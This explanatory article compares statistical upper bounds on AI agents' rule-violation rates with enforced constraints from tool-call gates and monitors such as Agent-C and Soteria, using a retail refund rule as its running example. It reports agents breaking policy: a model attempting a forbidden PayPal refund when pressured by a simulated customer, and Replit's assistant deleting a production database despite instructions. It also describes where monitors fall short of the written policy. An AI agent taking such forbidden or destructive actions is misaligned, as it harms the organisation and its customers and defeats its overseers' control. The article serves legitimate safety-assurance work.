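# Measured violation rates and enforced constraints for AI agents

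## What a measured violation rate claims and what an enforced constraint claims

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by making tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a request to run an outside function, such as looking up an order, sending a payment or deleting a file. Organisations that deploy agents usually give them a written policy, and each requirement in that policy is a rule. Because tool calls can move money and destroy data, an organisation often has to assure a customer, an auditor or its own management that its agent follows a particular rule.

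There are two ways to support an assurance that an agent will not break a rule. One is to run the agent on many test tasks, count how often it breaks the rule, and use the count to compute an upper bound that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. The other is to put a check between the agent and its tools that blocks any call that would break the rule. Both methods can produce a table showing 100% compliance, but the claims behind the tables are different, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the other.

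### The refund rule

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop. The agent can reach the shop's database of 500 users and 1,000 orders only through its tools, and a second language model plays the customer. Under the shop's returns policy, a refund "must either go to the original payment method, or an existing gift card". Without such a rule, a fraudster could divert the money. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against customers who adapt their attacks as they talk, applies the same rule to ordinary returns.

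To return an item, the agent calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order, the items and the payment method that will receive the refund. The refund rule restricts which payment method the agent may use. An episode is one complete run of the agent on one task, which here is one conversation from the customer's first message to the end. An episode breaks the rule if any refund goes to a payment method the rule does not permit. The breach happens at a definite moment, and nothing later in the conversation can repair it. A requirement that can only be broken in this way is called a safety property.

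A task success rate cannot replace a count of rule violations, because an agent can break a rule and still complete the task. Yao and colleagues score an episode mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and they point out that an agent can earn full marks even if it issues a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires.

Agents do try to break the refund rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The customer was scripted to call any refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its prompt but attempted the PayPal refund anyway.

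Their remedy, a system named Agent-C, is a gate, which checks each proposed tool call before it executes and allows or blocks it. A gate cannot work from an English sentence, so somebody has to restate the rule as a specification. For refunds, Kamath and colleagues require that the payment method match the one on record for the order, or that its identifier contain "gift_card". Each condition is a predicate, a yes-or-no fact that the gate can establish. Agent-C then uses a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, to check whether the proposed call is compatible with the specification and the calls already made. With the gate in place, the agent declined the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

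### The two claims in full

An organisation that relies on testing is in a position to assert this:

> **Measured claim.** With 95% confidence over the draw of the test episodes, an episode drawn from distribution D breaks the rule with probability at most p.

D is a stated mix of tasks, users and circumstances. For the claim to be of any use, D should resemble the deployment distribution, the mix that the agent meets in use. The probability that an episode from D breaks the rule is the violation rate, and p is an upper confidence bound on it. A shop might say that, with 95% confidence over the draw of 300 test conversations, a conversation from its ordinary returns traffic sends a refund to a forbidden destination with probability at most 1%. (Three hundred independent conversations without a violation would support that figure.)

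An organisation that relies on a gate asserts something of another form:

> **Enforced claim.** If the listed assumptions hold, then for every sequence of tool calls an agent might propose, the calls that execute satisfy specification S.

For the shop, S is the condition on payment methods. The assumptions would include at least that every return call passes through the gate, that the order record is correct, that nothing alters that record between the check and the refund, and that the gate's code has no relevant bugs. Kamath and colleagues explicitly state the third assumption, that no other process modifies the data their gate reads.

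*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes the same distinction. In it, "certified" safety means either enforcement on every stream of proposals, with the truth of the predicates taken as given, or a bound on risk under explicit probabilistic assumptions. A gate is sound in the first sense if no stream of proposals leads to an executed sequence that breaks the policy.

The measured claim is about an average over D, and an average can hide a reliable failure. If one customer in 200 demands a refund to PayPal and the agent gives in every time, the violation rate is 0.5%. The shop's bound of 1% is correct, but a fraudster who learns the trick will succeed on every attempt. The enforced claim doesn't depend on D. It covers every sequence, including any that a fraudster has yet to think of, so repeating the demand doesn't help.

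Even with the same model and policy, a measured violation rate can change substantially when the distribution of tasks changes. In Kamath and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a gate kept the whole retail policy on 93.04% of ordinary tasks, but on only 23.53% of 17 retail tasks in which the customer pursued a forbidden goal.

The measured claim involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The figure p concerns the chance of a violation in the agent's next episode. The 95% concerns the testing method. If the organisation repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. Up to one exercise in twenty may therefore produce a bound that is too low, and the organisation cannot tell from the result whether this has happened.

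The enforced claim contains no probability. Kamath and colleagues prove it for Agent-C by going through the gate's program line by line. The program can issue a tool call at only one point, which it reaches only after the solver has accepted the call. The one exception is a harmless call that records an error message. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so the model's randomness doesn't affect it. But the proof's assumptions can still fail by chance. If one order record in ten thousand is wrong, the gate will sometimes approve a refund to the wrong account, and we would have to measure how often that happens.

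The two claims also describe different things. A measured rate applies to one agent, meaning a particular model version with its prompt and tools, on one distribution, so it no longer holds if the model is replaced. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) argues against treating a model's own caution as enforcement partly because an update may raise or lower the violation rate unpredictably. Models can differ widely. On the ordinary retail tasks, the share of episodes that kept the policy without a gate ranged from 23.48% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 93.04% for Sonnet. With Agent-C as the gate, it was 100% for all five models tested.

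An enforced constraint applies at the interface between the agent and its tools, so it still holds if the model is replaced, though it may not if a tool is added. If the shop adds a function for issuing store credit, which the shop in *TACT-Bench* has, a specification written for return calls will not cover it.

Suppose that next week one refund goes to a forbidden PayPal account. This doesn't refute the measured claim, because a bound of 1% allows ten such episodes in every thousand. To refute it, a critic would need enough new episodes from D to show that the rate is above p. A single executed call that violates S while the assumptions hold refutes the enforced claim, even if millions of earlier calls complied. If the call violated S because an assumption failed, the enforced claim is not refuted, but the shop has still sent a refund to a forbidden account.

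Executed calls can also satisfy S and still break the written rule. Agent-C's specification checks for the text "gift_card" in an identifier, whereas the policy requires an *existing* gift card. This difference need not lead to violations in τ-bench, where the tools return an error for a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. In a shop whose tools lacked that check, a refund could go to a gift card that the customer does not own, and the enforced claim would still be true. The enforced claim does not give the residual rate, which is the rate at which the written rule is still broken with a gate in place.

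### Two tables that read 100%

A results table does not show whether a score is only a measured rate or also reflects an enforced constraint. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that reads a policy in English and judges whether the agent is complying. On their adversarial airline tasks, with Qwen3-14B as the agent, Agent-C and DynaGuard both scored 100.00%.

DynaGuard's score is only a count of results on 17 adversarial tasks, none of which had a violation. The judge can still err on the next call, and conformance was 74.70% with the same agent on ordinary airline tasks. Even if the 17 tasks were independent draws from some distribution, 17 clean results would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 16%. Agent-C's score follows from its theorem, so it would have been the same for any number of tasks as long as the theorem's assumptions held.

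The same question arises on a larger scale for Soteria. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests the system on 207 tasks, with 50 from an airline benchmark, 114 from a retail one and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files and office software. Four models, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted every task once, with no violations.

One can read those zeros as a measurement. If the 207 tasks were independent draws, 207 runs without a violation would put an upper bound of about 1.4% on one model's violation rate. An agent with a true rate of 1% would produce the same result about one time in eight. If the exposure, meaning the number of episodes the agent will run in the period the claim covers, is 10,000, a rate of 1.4% means about 140 violations.

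Even this reading is generous, because the bound applies to a mix of airline, retail and office tasks that no real deployment is likely to have. The 114 retail tasks alone would give a bound of about 2.6%. We also cannot pool the four models' results and count 828 clean runs. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which uses the same kind of bound, does not compute one from draws pooled over scenarios or training runs, because such draws do not share one violation probability. Sometimes zero observed violations support no bound at all. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) found no missing records in 155,946 requests to a service that approves tool calls, but concludes only that none occurred in those runs, because the decisions were not independent trials.

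He and colleagues instead claim a guarantee that rests on a monitor. Soteria has the agent draw up a plan and tries to verify it in advance, but the monitor checks every proposed call against the specifications and blocks any violating one, whether or not the plan passed. Their ablation supports this. On the airline tasks, Soteria committed 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash when the monitor was removed, and none when it was present. If the design is sound, the true rate of specification violations that the monitor can block is far below 1.4%. The 207 runs then test the software, because a single such violation would have exposed a bug or a false assumption.

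For two of the Toolathlon specifications in the table, the zero is an observation and lacks this backing. Both require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. Blocking a call cannot make a later call happen, and the monitor can establish only at the end of the task whether the agent read the file back.

Soteria captures the refund rule less well, because its specification for returns is looser than the written policy. It requires that the payment method come from the customer's profile or from the retrieved order. The customer who wanted the money on PayPal had a PayPal account as one of two payment methods, so a call to refund it there would satisfy the specification. Unless the tool itself refused the call, the refund would go through and break the shop's rule, and the table would still show 100%.

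Like Soteria, the gate in *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) is loose. It was built for the same retail benchmark and checks that a refund uses a payment method the agent has seen in the shop's records. Uddin and colleagues describe the result as better enforcement of the constraints they encoded, but not a complete proof of compliance.

The mismatch affects the measured reading of Soteria's result as much as the enforced one, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same specifications that the monitor enforces, after correcting some of those specifications while auditing the results. The 1.4% therefore bounds breaches of the specifications. To bound breaches of the refund rule itself, someone would have to score each refund in the retail transcripts against the policy's wording.

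## Computing an upper bound on the violation rate from test episodes

Suppose the shop has run a batch of test conversations, and a reviewer has checked every refund in them against the wording of the returns policy and counted the conversations that broke the refund rule. The methods in this section use that count to estimate how high the agent's true violation rate could be. Most of these methods assume that the conversations are independent draws from one distribution, which needs to be checked separately.

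### When no episode breaks the rule

If the violation rate is p, one episode passes without a violation with probability 1 − p, and n independent episodes all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. For fifty episodes, that probability is 0.5% if the violation rate is 10%, and 7.7% if it is 5%. Fifty episodes without a violation are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 10%, but weaker evidence against 5%.

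For 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean run would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 50 test episodes produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 5.8%. At any higher rate, a run of 50 episodes without a violation would occur less than one time in twenty. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formula for n episodes, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the chance of error that the tester accepts.

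When p is small, a simpler approximation is p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule slightly overestimates the bound, so it is safe to use.

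| Clean episodes | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.82% | 6.00% |
| 150 | 1.98% | 2.00% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% |
| 1,050 | 0.285% | 0.286% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.100% |

The shop has to double the number of clean episodes to halve the bound. It can never get the bound to zero, but a clean run is no evidence that the rate is above zero either, so the data are compatible with every rate from zero up to the upper bound. When *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found no harmful outputs in its samples, the lower bound was zero.

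Clean runs are also common when the true rate is well above zero. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it gives an upper bound of 0.57%. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean run 59.4% of the time. Reporting the bound is therefore much more informative than reporting only that no harmful outputs were observed.

### When some episodes break it

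The same reasoning works when the test does contain violations. Instead of the chance of a clean run, we use the chance of seeing k violations or fewer, where k is the number observed. This gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n + C(n,1) p (1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n episodes contain the violations. The first term is the chance of no violations, the second the chance of exactly one, and so on up to k. When k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the formula for a clean run.

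Suppose the reviewer finds 2 violations in 300 conversations, an observed rate of 0.67%. To find the upper bound, we raise the assumed true rate until the chance of 2 or fewer violations falls to 5%. At a true rate of 1%, that chance is 42%, so 1% is compatible with the result. The chance falls to 17% at a rate of 1.5% and to 6% at a rate of 2%. At 2.08%, the chances of zero, one and two violations are 0.18%, 1.15% and 3.67%, which add up to 5.0%. The upper bound is therefore 2.08%, about three times the observed rate.

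Nobody has to do this search by hand. The solution is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet returns as `BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n-k)`. (When k = n, the bound is 1.) For a quick estimate when violations are rare and n is large, we can divide one of these numerators by n:

| Violations observed | Numerator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
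| 3 | 7.8 |

For the case above, 6.3/300 gives 2.1%.

This procedure gives a bound below the true violation rate in at most 5% of tests, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) shows in a short proof. The chance of seeing k or fewer violations falls as the true rate rises. So if the bound is below the true rate, the observed count or a lower one had less than a 5% chance of occurring at the true rate. By definition, counts that low occur less than 5% of the time.

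The chance of error is often smaller in practice because counts are whole numbers. If an agent's true violation rate is 2% and the test has 300 episodes, only a count of 0 or 1 gives a bound below 2%. The probability of such a count is 1.7%, so the method's actual confidence is 98.3% here, above the guaranteed minimum of 95%.

### Why the normal approximation and Hoeffding's inequality do badly here

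Many introductory courses teach a different interval, which treats the observed rate as roughly normally distributed. *ChannelGuard* (2026), which tests defences for systems of several language models, gives this interval's half-width as 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of episodes. With no violations, p̂ and the half-width are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the shop ran 50 episodes or 3,000.

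The normal approximation still gives too low an upper limit when the test finds one violation. For 1 violation in 300 episodes, the one-sided version of the formula (with 1.645 in place of 1.96) gives 0.88%, while the exact bound is 1.57%. An agent with a true rate of 1% will show zero or one violation in about 20% of such tests, and each time the approximation will put the limit below the true rate, even though its nominal error rate is 5%.

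Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid upper bound, but a very loose one when violations are rare. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents it alongside the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, the one-sided Hoeffding bound is p̂ + √(ln 20 / 2n). After 300 clean episodes it gives 7.1%, compared with 1.0% for the exact bound. After 3,000 it gives 2.2%, compared with 0.1%. To reach 1% with Hoeffding, the shop would need about 15,000 clean episodes instead of the 299 needed for the exact bound.

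Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it has to hold for any outcome between 0 and 1, so it makes no use of the low variance of an outcome that is almost always zero. Its margin also shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* (Zhang and Kang) applies the inequality to agents and acknowledges that it can be overly conservative when the variance is small. The paper suggests the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance. Its version gives about 4.1% after 300 episodes without a violation, which is lower than Hoeffding's bound but still four times the exact one. These inequalities are useful when an evaluator gives graded scores between 0 and 1, but there is no reason to prefer them to the exact calculation for a yes-or-no violation.

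### What a Bayesian interval adds

The 95% describes the testing method. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, though published work can confuse the two. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) calculates how many times to repeat a software test whose outcome is random. For a violation rate of 1% and an error probability of 2%, it gives 390 runs. If the true rate is 1% or more, 390 runs will expose a violation with a probability of at least 98%. But the paper also says that if all the runs pass, the property holds with that probability. This doesn't follow, because the probability that the property holds also depends on how likely it was to hold before the test.

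A Bayesian analysis makes that starting point explicit. The analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution over possible violation rates, and updates it with the test results. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, 300 clean episodes give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.990%. This is almost the same as the exact confidence bound of 0.994%, although the two numbers have different meanings. The analysis also gives a 1 in 302 chance, or about 0.33%, of a violation in the next episode.

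The two calculations give similar numbers because both use a beta distribution, with slightly different parameters. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to decide whether to accept changes to a grading rubric, points out that the beta distribution in these bounds is only a way to compute them, not a prior.

When tests find few or no violations, the choice of prior matters a good deal. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. After the same 300 clean episodes, it gives an upper limit of 0.64%. Suppose the shop instead uses a prior equivalent to 299 extra clean episodes, because an earlier version of the agent behaved well. The limit then drops to 0.50% with no new tests. That may be reasonable if the old evidence carries over to the new agent, but an auditor who doubts this will want to see the limit calculated without that evidence.

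Kaur calculates how far a clean run should shift someone's belief between two possible harm rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 1/14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of about 43%.

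### A compliant agent can fail the test

A test can fail to show that an agent meets its target violation rate even when the agent does meet it. A test's power is the probability that it supports the desired conclusion when that conclusion is true. Power is often low in tests for rare violations.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, a study from November 2026, tests planning software in a wargame simulator, with 200 missions per scenario and a 5% limit on the violation rate. A policy can have up to 10 violations and still have an observed rate within the limit, but the 95% upper bound is below 5% only if there are at most 4 violations. With 4 violations, the bound is 4.5%. The lower confidence bound exceeds 5% only if there are at least 16 violations, so a result of 5 to 15 violations is inconclusive.

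A policy with a true rate of 3% or 4% is within the limit, but it will usually fail to earn the bound. The binomial formula shows how often a policy would pass:

| True violation rate | Chance of at most 4 violations in 200 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 63% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 3% |

In the study, the software recommended a single plan in 60 combinations of method, scenario and training run, across four of the learning methods. The observed violation rate was within the limit in 56 of these combinations, and the upper bound was within it in 52. In the four where only the observed rate was within the limit, the plan might well have been compliant, but 200 missions were too few to confirm it.

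With 300 episodes and a limit of 1%, the shop can pass the agent only if there are no violations. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass just 22% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the shop could allow 4 violations, and the same agent would pass 44% of the time. So a failed test is weak evidence that an agent is over the limit. The number of episodes should depend on the agent's likely violation rate as well as on the limit.

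Fifty episodes cannot support a 5% limit, because even with no violations the upper bound is 5.8%. At least 59 episodes are needed. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment on checks that replace a model's doubtful answers. The statistical test needed at least six tasks on which the outcome changed, but the model had made only four errors that a check could correct, so even a perfect check could not have produced a significant result. Sethi recommends counting the available errors before spending the budget.

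The problem affects published safety claims as well. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a claim that its success rate is below a threshold. The mathematics is the same as for violations, with each successful attempt counted as a violation. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For instance, failing to elicit a capability in fifty attempts could not support a claim that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

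Readers outside an AI company often cannot compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from its published results, because the calculation requires the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Kaur looked through nine public safety disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that reported both.

Comparing two agents takes even more data. Kaur estimates that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time, even though a run with no harmful responses on the same prompts is enough to put one model's rate below 1%.

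### Stopping when the results look good

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the shop chose the number of episodes in advance. Watching the results and stopping as soon as they are good enough breaks this assumption. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls this "peeking" and warns that it invalidates ordinary confidence intervals.

Extending the test each time the agent fails makes the result invalid. Suppose the shop wants to show a rate below 5% and plans to pass the agent if 59 episodes are clean. One violation occurs, so the shop continues to 93 episodes, where one violation would be acceptable. If the agent fails again, the shop tries 124 episodes with two violations allowed, then 153 with three, and 181 with four. Any one of these tests would be valid if the shop had planned that test alone, because it would pass an agent with a true rate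 of 5% no more than 5% of the time.

Repeated looks together are much more lenient than a single look. An agent exactly at the limit has a 4.8% chance of passing at the first look, a 7.5% chance of having passed by the second, and an 11.7% chance by the fifth. If the shop kept testing forever and checked after every episode, the agent would be certain to pass eventually.

The extra risk comes entirely from giving the agent another chance to pass after a violation. If a team fails the agent at its first violation, it can check the running count as often as it likes without adding risk, because the agent can still pass only by completing 59 episodes without a violation.

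If the shop wants several looks, it can plan them in advance and divide the 5% error among them. With five looks at 1% each, the agent would need 90 clean episodes to pass at the first look, instead of 59. Arviv and colleagues use a more efficient method from clinical trials, group sequential testing, which sets one stricter threshold for all the planned looks. On a leaderboard of vision-language models, their approach saved 80% of the evaluation cost when a margin of 2.5 percentage points was acceptable. But their version relies on a normal approximation, so it is poorly suited to cases with only a few violations.

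### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

Other methods let the shop check the results after every episode. The oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares the limit, say 5%, with a lower rate that the shop expects of its agent, say 1%. The shop starts with a score of 1 and, after each episode, multiplies it by the probability of that episode's result at a 1% violation rate divided by its probability at 5%.

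A clean episode has a probability of 0.99 at the better rate and 0.95 at the limit, so it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. A violation multiplies the score by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The shop passes the agent when the score reaches 20, which takes 73 episodes if there are no violations. Each violation adds about 40 episodes.

The threshold is 20 because it keeps the chance of wrongly passing the agent to at most 5%. The score behaves like a gambler's money. If the true violation rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is above 5%, the gambler's odds are worse. The 5% limit therefore holds however often the shop checks the score and whenever it stops. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language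 models with fewer labelled examples, uses the general form of this idea, the e-process.

The shop can also set a threshold for stopping the test and failing the agent. If the threshold is a score of 0.1, the shop will fail an agent with a true violation rate of 1% at most one time in ten. Two violations in the first twenty episodes would be enough to reach the threshold.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a test of this type needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In the example, such a saving arises because an agent with a true rate of 1% reaches a score of 20 after about 120 episodes on average, while the fixed test in the planning study always takes 200.

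A fixed test needs only 59 episodes without a violation, whereas the sequential test needs 73. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that, with a cap of n trials and the same permitted error, no procedure has more power than a test that runs all n, counts the violations, and uses a random draw in borderline cases. The sequential test saves episodes on average, but it doesn't give more certainty for the same maximum number of episodes.

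The result also depends on the choice of the better rate. In the example, an agent with a true rate between about 2.5% and the 5% limit tends to lose more from violations than it gains from clean episodes, so it may never reach 20. A fixed test with enough episodes would almost certainly pass the same agent.

A confidence sequence covers every possible rate instead of a single limit. The shop keeps a separate score for each rate and rules out a rate once its score reaches 20. The highest rate not ruled out is an upper bound on the violation rate. With at least 95% confidence, the bound is correct at every sample size at once, so the shop can stop whenever it wants and report the current figure. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies a confidence sequence to the rate of invalid answers. The procedure can show that the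 rate is within the limit or above it, or end without a decision when the sampling budget runs out.

The freedom to stop testing at any time raises the upper bound. One standard construction, which weights every alternative rate equally, gives a bound of 4.1% after 200 clean episodes, compared with 1.5% for a test of fixed size. After 3,000 clean episodes it gives 0.37%, compared with 0.10%. Constructions that put more weight on low rates give a lower bound when the agent's true violation rate is low.

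The gambling argument also works when the episodes are not independent. It only requires that, if the agent is over the limit, the next episode has at least a 5% chance of a violation, whatever happened earlier. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds on this to certify groups of agents that tend to fail together. In the paper's simulations, the false certification rate was at most 4.71%.

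### Testing many rules at once

Suppose the shop computes a separate 95% bound for each of 20 rules in its returns policy. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average up to one of the 20 may be too low. If the errors were independent and each had the full 5% probability, the chance that at least one bound is too low would be 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of rules. With 20 rules, each bound gets an error probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which means 99.75% confidence. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the 20 bounds is too low is at most 5%. This is true even if the rules tend to be broken together, so the shop can score the same episodes against all 20.

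For a clean run, the correction replaces ln 20, about 3.0, with ln 400, about 6.0. After 300 clean episodes, the bound for each rule is 2.0% instead of 1.0%. The shop needs 597 clean episodes instead of 299 for a 1% bound, so twenty times as many rules require only about twice as many episodes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give this correction for evaluating several capabilities at once, along with a less strict one named after Simes.

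The shop can sometimes avoid the correction by counting an episode as a violation if it breaks *any* of the 20 rules. If all 300 episodes are clean, the rate of breaking at least one rule is below 1% with 95% confidence. No single rule can be broken more often than that, so the 1% bound applies to each rule. But if the agent broke only one of the rules, and did so in 10 episodes, the combined bound would rise to about 5.6%, even for the 19 rules it never broke. Separate bounds with the Bonferroni correction would give 2.0% for each of those 19.

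The shop has to choose between these approaches before it sees the results, because picking whichever gives the better number is another form of peeking. It should also report which one it used. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* states that its bounds are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so the 95% confidence applies to each bound separately, not to the whole set.

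## Setting the tolerable rate and the number of episodes it takes to show it

The limits of 1% and 5% in the shop's tests so far were arbitrary. A real limit should depend on how much harm a violation does and how often the agent will run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. These engineers may reject a component that fails rarely but catastrophically, and accept one that fails more often but always harmlessly.

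### From harm to a target rate

Suppose a refund to a forbidden account costs the shop $80 on average, and the shop is willing to lose $800 a month this way. It can then tolerate ten violations a month. If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, the tolerable violation rate is 10/100,000, or 0.01%.

This calculation suits small losses that add up, but some violations are too harmful to accept even once. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted an entire production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions. For a rule against such deletions, an organisation would limit the chance of *any* violation. Suppose its agent runs 12,000 episodes a year and the organisation accepts a 5% annual chance of at least one deletion. If p is the violation rate per episode, (1 − p)^12,000 must be at least 0.95, so p can be at most 0.00043%, or about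 one in 234,000 episodes.

A violation rate that sounds low can permit a lot of harm across many conversations. At 100,000 conversations a month, an upper bound of 0.1% still allows an average of 100 violations a month. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, about one month in six would have 110 or more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for GPT-5.2-Thinking, which complied in 99.9441% of cases on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks. That rate still means over 500 failures per million queries.

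The expected number of violations is different from the chance of at least one. If each of a million queries a day has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the expected number is one a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and also approximates the daily chance of at least one harmful output as 1. That chance is actually 63%, because some days have several harmful outputs and others have none. Multiplying the rate by the number of queries approximates the chance well only when the result is far below 1.

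### Calls, episodes and months

An evaluation may report violations per tool call when the shop needs a rate per conversation. If each call breaks the rule with probability p, and an episode has H calls, the chance that the episode contains a violation is

1 − (1 − p)^H

With p = 0.1% and 20 calls, this gives 1.98%.

The formula holds if every call has the same chance of breaking the rule, given that no earlier call in the episode has broken it. Agents often won't meet this condition. A customer who has talked the agent into one forbidden refund may easily get two more, so violations cluster in a few conversations and the episode rate is lower than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, either all 20 calls break the rule or none do, and the episode rate is 0.1%. The episode rate can never exceed the expected number of violations per episode, which is p times the average number of calls.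 Here that is 0.02, so the shop can safely use an episode rate of 2% when it knows nothing about clustering.

The rate also depends on which calls are counted, because only return calls can break the refund rule. If one call in ten is a return call, a rate of 0.1% over all calls is 1% over return calls, and an agent that looks up more orders will appear safer even if it breaks the rule just as often. Counting episodes avoids both problems, and the shop can then multiply the rate by the number of conversations in a month to estimate how many will include a violation.

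*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that whether testing is practical depends on the unit used for the failure rate. Claiming a failure probability of one in a million per use with 99% confidence requires 4.61 million successful tests. Claiming the same figure per hour requires 4.61 million hours of testing, which would take a single machine over 500 years.

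### What each limit costs to show

The table gives the number of clean episodes needed for 95% confidence. The costs and running times are illustrative. They assume that each test conversation uses 100,000 tokens, including the simulated customer's, at $2 per million tokens, and takes two minutes, with 100 conversations running at a time.

| Limit | Average violations allowed per 100,000 episodes | Clean episodes needed | Token cost | Running time |
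|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | $60 | 6 minutes |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | $600 | 1 hour |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 | $6,000 | 10 hours |
| One in a million | 0.1 | about 3 million | $600,000 | 42 days |

Testing against a limit of 0.01% is affordable for short conversations but expensive for longer jobs. If a coding task takes two hours and $10 in tokens, the same 29,956 episodes cost about $300,000 and take 25 days with 100 running at a time. Scoring can cost more than running the agent. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each transcript would need about 1,000 hours, so at this scale a program or another model has to do most of the scoring.

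Ordinary software is much faster to test. Ashmore reports a test environment that ran and checked 320 cases per second on one processor core. At that speed, three million tests take under three hours.

The table also assumes that no violation occurs. A single violation raises each required number of episodes by more than half. An agent only slightly better than the limit will usually fail the test, as the discussion of statistical power showed.

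### The chance of a clean month

A shop may care less about the violation rate than about whether next month will pass without a violation. The uniform prior (every rate equally plausible) gives a simple answer. After n clean episodes, the probability density of the rate is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. If the rate is p, the next m episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)^m. Multiplying the two and integrating over p gives

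chance of m further clean episodes = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If m equals n, the result is just over one half, which is the chance that n clean tests will be followed by n more clean episodes. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that every episode will be clean is 2.9% for the next 100,000 and 0.3% for the next million.

For a 95% chance of a period with no violations, the shop needs about 19 clean tests for every episode in the period, or 1.9 million for one month. The confidence-bound approach requires 58 clean tests per episode, or 5.8 million for the month, to give 95% confidence that the chance of any violation that month is at most 5%.

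With the Jeffreys prior, 3,000 tests without a violation give a 5.5% chance that the next million episodes will also have none, 18 times the chance with the uniform prior. The tests provide very little information about rates as low as one in a million, so the answer depends largely on the prior.

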